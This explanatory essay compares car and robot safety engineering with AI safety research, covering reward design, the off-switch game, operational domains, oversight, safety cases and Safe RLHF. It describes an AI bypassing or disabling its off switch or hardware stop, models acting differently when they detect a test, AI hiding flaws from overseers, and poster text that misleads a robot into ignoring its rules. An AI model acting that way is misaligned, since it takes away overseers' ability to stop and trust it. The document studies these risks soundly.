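The parcel robot shows how easily this happens. Suppose it earns 1 point for every metre it moves towards a dock 100 metres away and loses 20 for a collision. If it crashes halfway, it scores 50 − 20 = 30, while a robot that stays put scores 0. With a penalty of 60, the robot that crashes halfway scores −10, which correctly ranks it below the one that stays put, but a robot that hit something every 70 metres would still score better than one that never moved. The penalty has to be a million for a robot to break even at one collision every 1,000 kilometres.

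Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine reward functions and compared it with human crash rates. Even the strictest function scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but it could hardly be wrong by a factor of 2,000. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world standards.

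The numbers come from research papers, not cars on sale, and a lenient reward doesn't prove that the trained car crashed often. Leniency may also help with training, because a car that is just starting to learn may never move if it loses a million points for each collision. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can choose a penalty that suits real roads, start training with a smaller one, and raise it as the driving improves.

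They also found that at least 13 of the 19 reward functions used reward shaping, which means they included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A car that loses reward for changing lanes is discouraged from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Researchers call reward shaping "safe" if it is guaranteed not to harm the learning, so a car trained with "safe" shaping could still run someone over.

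The match with ISO 21448 fails because training searches for behaviour that scores well. A missing requirement does no harm until the system meets a triggering condition, such as a puddle, but a learning system can find a gap in its reward without any change in its surroundings, as the rescanning robot did. ISO 21448 also covers problems that no reward can fix, such as a camera that can't see in the dark.

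A safety engineer would have asked the reward designers how many collisions per kilometre were tolerable. Few of the penalties seem to be based on such a number, and all eight design teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. Engineers who use ISO 21448 and look for triggering conditions only on the road may, in turn, overlook dangerous behaviour that the training objective encourages in ordinary driving.

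### Emergency stops and the off-switch game

An emergency stop lets a person end whatever a machine is doing. A driverless car may instead have to reach a minimal-risk state by itself, for example by parking at the side of the road. The related question in AI risk research is whether a capable machine would let a person switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the question as a game between a person and a robot. The robot can bypass the person and take an action at once, for example by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

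Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits, and the person knows which case applies and chooses rationally, the person blocks the bad action and the average is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a robot never loses by waiting for a rational person, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting.

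The result is weaker if people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* on average, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 40 percent. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, *e* has to be below 5 percent. In this example, the robot should defer only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

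The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files for its user. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

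| Value of running the code | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So an assistant that has exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational user still has a reason to bypass that user. If it could tell the user which code it had, it could always leave the decision to the user, and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues also found cases in which partial communication, or a better-informed user, makes the assistant defer less.

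An engineer might object that the game gives the robot an option it shouldn't have. If the parcel robot's stop button cuts the power through a circuit that the software cannot affect, the robot's incentives don't matter. This works well for a simple carrier. But Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of AI that acts physically, warn that a robot with access to its own hardware might remove such safeguards. A robot that can use a screwdriver, for example, could open a panel covering the circuit.

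The off-switch game treats "off" as harmless. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that people attributed to a mobile network overloaded by the crowd at a nearby concert. They ask what would happen if an earthquake cut communications. The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had already stopped and did the further damage while pulling over, so neither "always stop" nor "always clear the road" is a safe rule. Garber and colleagues' version of the game can represent a dangerous stop, because it lets the value of switching off depend on the situation. But it has only one round, so it leaves out how a stopped machine affects the traffic behind it.

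### Operational design domains and distribution shift

A car outside its operational design domain and a model given data unlike its training data are both in conditions that nobody prepared them for. People write down the car's operational design domain, but the training data define the model's training distribution even if nobody describes it.

A machine can therefore be within its approved domain but outside its training data, or the reverse. If the company approves the parcel robot only for dry floors and good light, a kneeling worker in those conditions is within the domain but may be unlike anything in the training pictures. The pictures may also include thousands of wet floors, which the company has excluded because of the brakes. Monitoring only the weather and lighting would miss the unfamiliar worker, and monitoring only how unusual the pictures look would let the robot drive onto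 the wet floor.

The domain can also include assumptions about how others behave. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example of aircraft collision avoidance, the domain limits the thrust and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) that each aircraft may use. Engineers can calculate with such limits, but limits on what people do are harder to find. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that generative AI trained on human behaviour could help supply them.

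In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf proposed operational design domains for general AI models, which have no obvious limits on their use. She compares the task to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and nobody tries to certify "generic" vehicles. Similarly, developers would assess a general model separately for each intended use. Her description of a domain has five parts:

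- the application, with 17 sample areas such as law, health and journalism
- the people involved, including users, those whose data the model uses, and those it makes decisions about
- the route by which a hazard could arise, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and religion
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and equipment

An assessor looks for hazards in each combination and rates them by probability and severity. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model produces biased text that harms some groups more than others. She rates the severity as critical and the probability as occasional, meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

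The proposal replaces an unanswerable question, whether a model is safe for everything, with several answerable ones. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes could find out whether anyone has assessed the model for that. But some of the proposal's five parts are not operating conditions, as road and weather are for a car. Protected characteristics such as age describe who might be harmed, so they belong in a risk assessment rather than in the definition of an operating domain.

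The boundary is also harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a car. A car can measure rain to check whether it is within its approved conditions, but a chatbot approved for fiction and not for legal advice has to work out whether a question about a contract comes from a novelist or a tenant. Khlaaf says that estimating how likely such a model is to cause harm remains an open problem, so even when the domain is well described, the assessor may have to guess the likelihood of harm and can judge only its severity.

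Machine learning researchers might report that a model's accuracy fell from 95 to 88 percent in a new hospital without saying whether anyone should use it there. Engineers who define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, have to make that decision. But they can too easily assume that they know which conditions matter. For example, they would be unlikely to list yellow vests on shelves as a hazard until they found that a detector had learned to treat a yellow vest as a person.

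### Supervising automation and overseeing AI

A driver who supervises a car's automation and a person who checks an AI system's work both have to catch the rare mistakes of a machine that is usually right. Koopman and Widen describe an investigation into a driving feature after a series of collisions with emergency vehicles. The investigation came to cover at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. No single reproducible defect explained the crashes, and the eventual recall concerned a pattern in which the system had not done enough to keep drivers attentive or to prevent use outside its intended conditions. When one system kept hitting stopped and crossing vehicles, its manufacturer said that drivers were supposed to avoid such collisions themselves, but the crashes continued.

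A design that relies on a supervisor doesn't ensure that anyone supervises. Khlaaf similarly criticizes AI developers who point to a "human in the loop" without saying what that person is there to do. She lists nine possible roles from earlier research, including correcting errors, taking responsibility, slowing a process down, and one called "warm body". A company that hires someone to take responsibility shouldn't count on that person to catch errors.

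Supervision can also make results worse. Suppose an AI system makes one wrong decision in 1,000, and a supervisor blocks 90 percent of the wrong decisions and 2 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, the supervisor prevents 0.9 errors on average and blocks about 20 right decisions. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 22 times as much harm as a needless block. An error at a power station probably does that much harm, but a bad film recommendation doesn't.

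Alt and colleagues mention the "ironies of automation", an older idea that people who stop doing a task lose the practical understanding they need to control it. This applies both to pilots who rarely fly by hand and to programmers who rarely write code. They may be worse at catching errors after five years than on their first day.

The comparison between drivers and programmers fails when the system is better at the task than its supervisor. A distracted driver can see a fire engine by looking up, but a programmer may study a stronger system's code with full attention and still not see what is wrong with it, so an alarm that restores attention won't help the programmer. Garber and colleagues cite research showing that an AI system trained by people who see only part of what it does can learn to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

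In the off-switch game, an assistant that knows everything its user knows never needs to defer to the user. The proof assumes that the assistant wants exactly what the user wants. People oversee AI systems partly because they can't be sure of that, so the theorem doesn't justify removing oversight.

### Safety cases for cars and for frontier AI

Google DeepMind's policy for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, uses the term "safety case", which also appears in a car standard. In both fields, developers have to state a claim about safety and connect it to evidence, which makes it easier for critics to find a weak step in the argument.

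Even car standards differ on what a safety case must show. ISO 26262 describes a safety case as an argument that functional safety is achieved, supported by evidence from the development work. Such a case can therefore be complete without covering a camera that works as designed but fails to detect a person. UL 4600 requires a case that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe.

A developer might argue that a frontier model isn't capable of some serious harm, such as planning a large cyberattack, or that safeguards would stop it. Arguments that a model lacks an ability go out of date quickly, because the next version may have that ability, or the same version may gain it once a user connects it to better tools. A similar argument about a parcel robot, that it can't push through a steel fence, holds until someone changes the robot or the fence.

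Khlaaf considers safety cases necessary but identifies two difficulties in applying the methods of safety-critical software to AI. First, it is hard to set a tolerable risk for each harm, since nobody can yet quantify how often these systems will fail in new ways. Second, the techniques engineers use to build confidence in software, such as mathematical proof and comprehensive testing, don't yet work for large learned models.

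Her criticism is more serious than it may appear because software engineers had already given up measured failure rates as evidence. A worn brake fails at a rate that people can measure, but a programming mistake is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers therefore judge software largely by how rigorously people specified, wrote and checked it. A developer can build a learned model just as carefully, but the care goes into how the model learns, and the model may still behave in ways nobody expected. So a safety case for a frontier model lacks both the failure rates that support a case for brakes and much of the evidence that supports a case for ordinary software.

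AI developers can reply that if they waited for methods as good as those in aviation, they would have no structured argument in the meantime. This is a fair reason to write safety cases now, but it doesn't make them equal to the ones engineers write for trains, though the shared name could lead a reader to think so. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that society should set the tolerable risk before a developer argues that a system meets it, and this objection applies however good the evidence becomes.

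Car engineers have less experience with systems that may behave differently when they detect a test. If cars come to rely on models that can distinguish a test track from a street, their safety cases will also have to address that possibility.

### Constrained reinforcement learning for language models

One method from safe reinforcement learning has already worked in language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score higher. A single score works poorly for a request such as how to become a serial killer, because the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one.

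In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The raters also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One model learned from the helpfulness rankings and gave each answer a reward *R*. Another learned from the harm judgements and gave each answer a cost *C*, above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones.

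Dai and colleagues first stated the goal as the highest average reward with a cost of at most zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they settled for an average. Training makes E[ *R* ] as large as possible while keeping

E[ C ] + d ≤ 0

where *d* is a number the designer chooses to control how likely harmful answers are. This is the limit on average cost from the constrained Markov decision process, applied to text.

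The method enforces the limit by maximising *R* − *λC*, where *λ* is the weight given to harm. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Suppose a dangerous answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At *λ* = 1 the dangerous answer scores 3 and the refusal 2, so the method prefers the dangerous answer. At *λ* = 2 the dangerous answer scores 1 and the refusal 3, so it prefers the refusal. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and the moderate ones also did worse than the adjustable weight.

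They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Human raters judged 53.08 percent of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. They also preferred the final model's answers by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on chess's Elo scale, which would correspond to winning about 89 and 80 percent of direct comparisons. The results are dated, since they come from a 2023 model that answered single questions, but they show that a method first developed for agents such as robots could make a chatbot both more helpful and less harmful.

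"Cost" here is a learned prediction of how harmful people would find a text, whereas in safe reinforcement learning it often counts entries into forbidden states. A combined cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, agreed with the raters about whether an answer was safe in about 86 percent of cases.

The change also means that a limit of zero on the average no longer rules out every violation, because harmless answers have negative costs that can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average of −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls the limit in this method a "predefined safety threshold". This threshold is a point on a learned scale that has no unit, though a functional safety engineer might take the term to mean a tolerable rate of harm.

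Later researchers have tried to make the limit stricter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

Bajcsy and Fisac propose carrying over a different tool, the safety filter. It would predict where a conversation might lead and change a chatbot's answer just enough to prevent harm. In their example of a child who wants to heat food, the chatbot would specify a microwave-safe bowl before the child picks up a metal one. Safe RLHF, by contrast, scores each answer in isolation. The filter is still a proposal, and it is much harder to build for a chatbot than for the parcel robot because there is no equation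 for predicting what a child will do next.

### Robots that need both vocabularies

Both sets of terms apply to robots that run on foundation models. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that handle objects over many steps, and adds two kinds of safety to the physical and semantic kinds. Suppose the parcel robot now has an arm and must load a shelf. **Procedural safety** fails if the robot does things in the wrong order, such as loading the shelf before anyone has bolted it to the wall. **Operational safety** fails if the robot carries on when it no longer has good reason to, for instance after its camera has slipped.

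A perception error can cause physical damage much later. If the robot misreads a label in the first minute, there may be no damage until the tenth minute, when it stacks a heavy box on a fragile one. A barrier function that monitors the arm's distance from people would not detect a problem in the meantime.

Kim and colleagues also count reliability, robustness and alignment as evidence of safety only when a study ties them to something like a reduced hazard or an avoided unsafe state, a rule that both sides could use. For example, showing that a robot follows instructions 10 percent more often does not show that it is safer, though it might if the extra instructions were orders to stop. By this standard, they find limited evidence for methods that try to make the learned policy itself safe, and weak formal support for long tasks that involve a lot of contact.

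Contact is a problem for both traditions. Alt and colleagues point out that safety for driverless cars centres on avoiding collisions, while a robot that packs shelves has to touch things all day. They say that existing standards treat safety mechanically and aim to prevent collisions with dangerous force, so most applications that involve contact need fences or similar equipment. This somewhat understates what the standards cover, since ISO/TS 15066 gives limits within which a robot may touch a person. But a robot could stay within those limits and still cause harm, for example by handing a knife to a toddler.

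The two groups still disagree about what counts as a safety problem. Alt and colleagues include attacks in which text on a poster or a bag misleads a robot into ignoring its rules. Kim and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey because they consider them mainly a security matter. A warehouse manager who relied on the survey alone could cover all four of its kinds of safety without checking whether text on a sign can mislead the robot.
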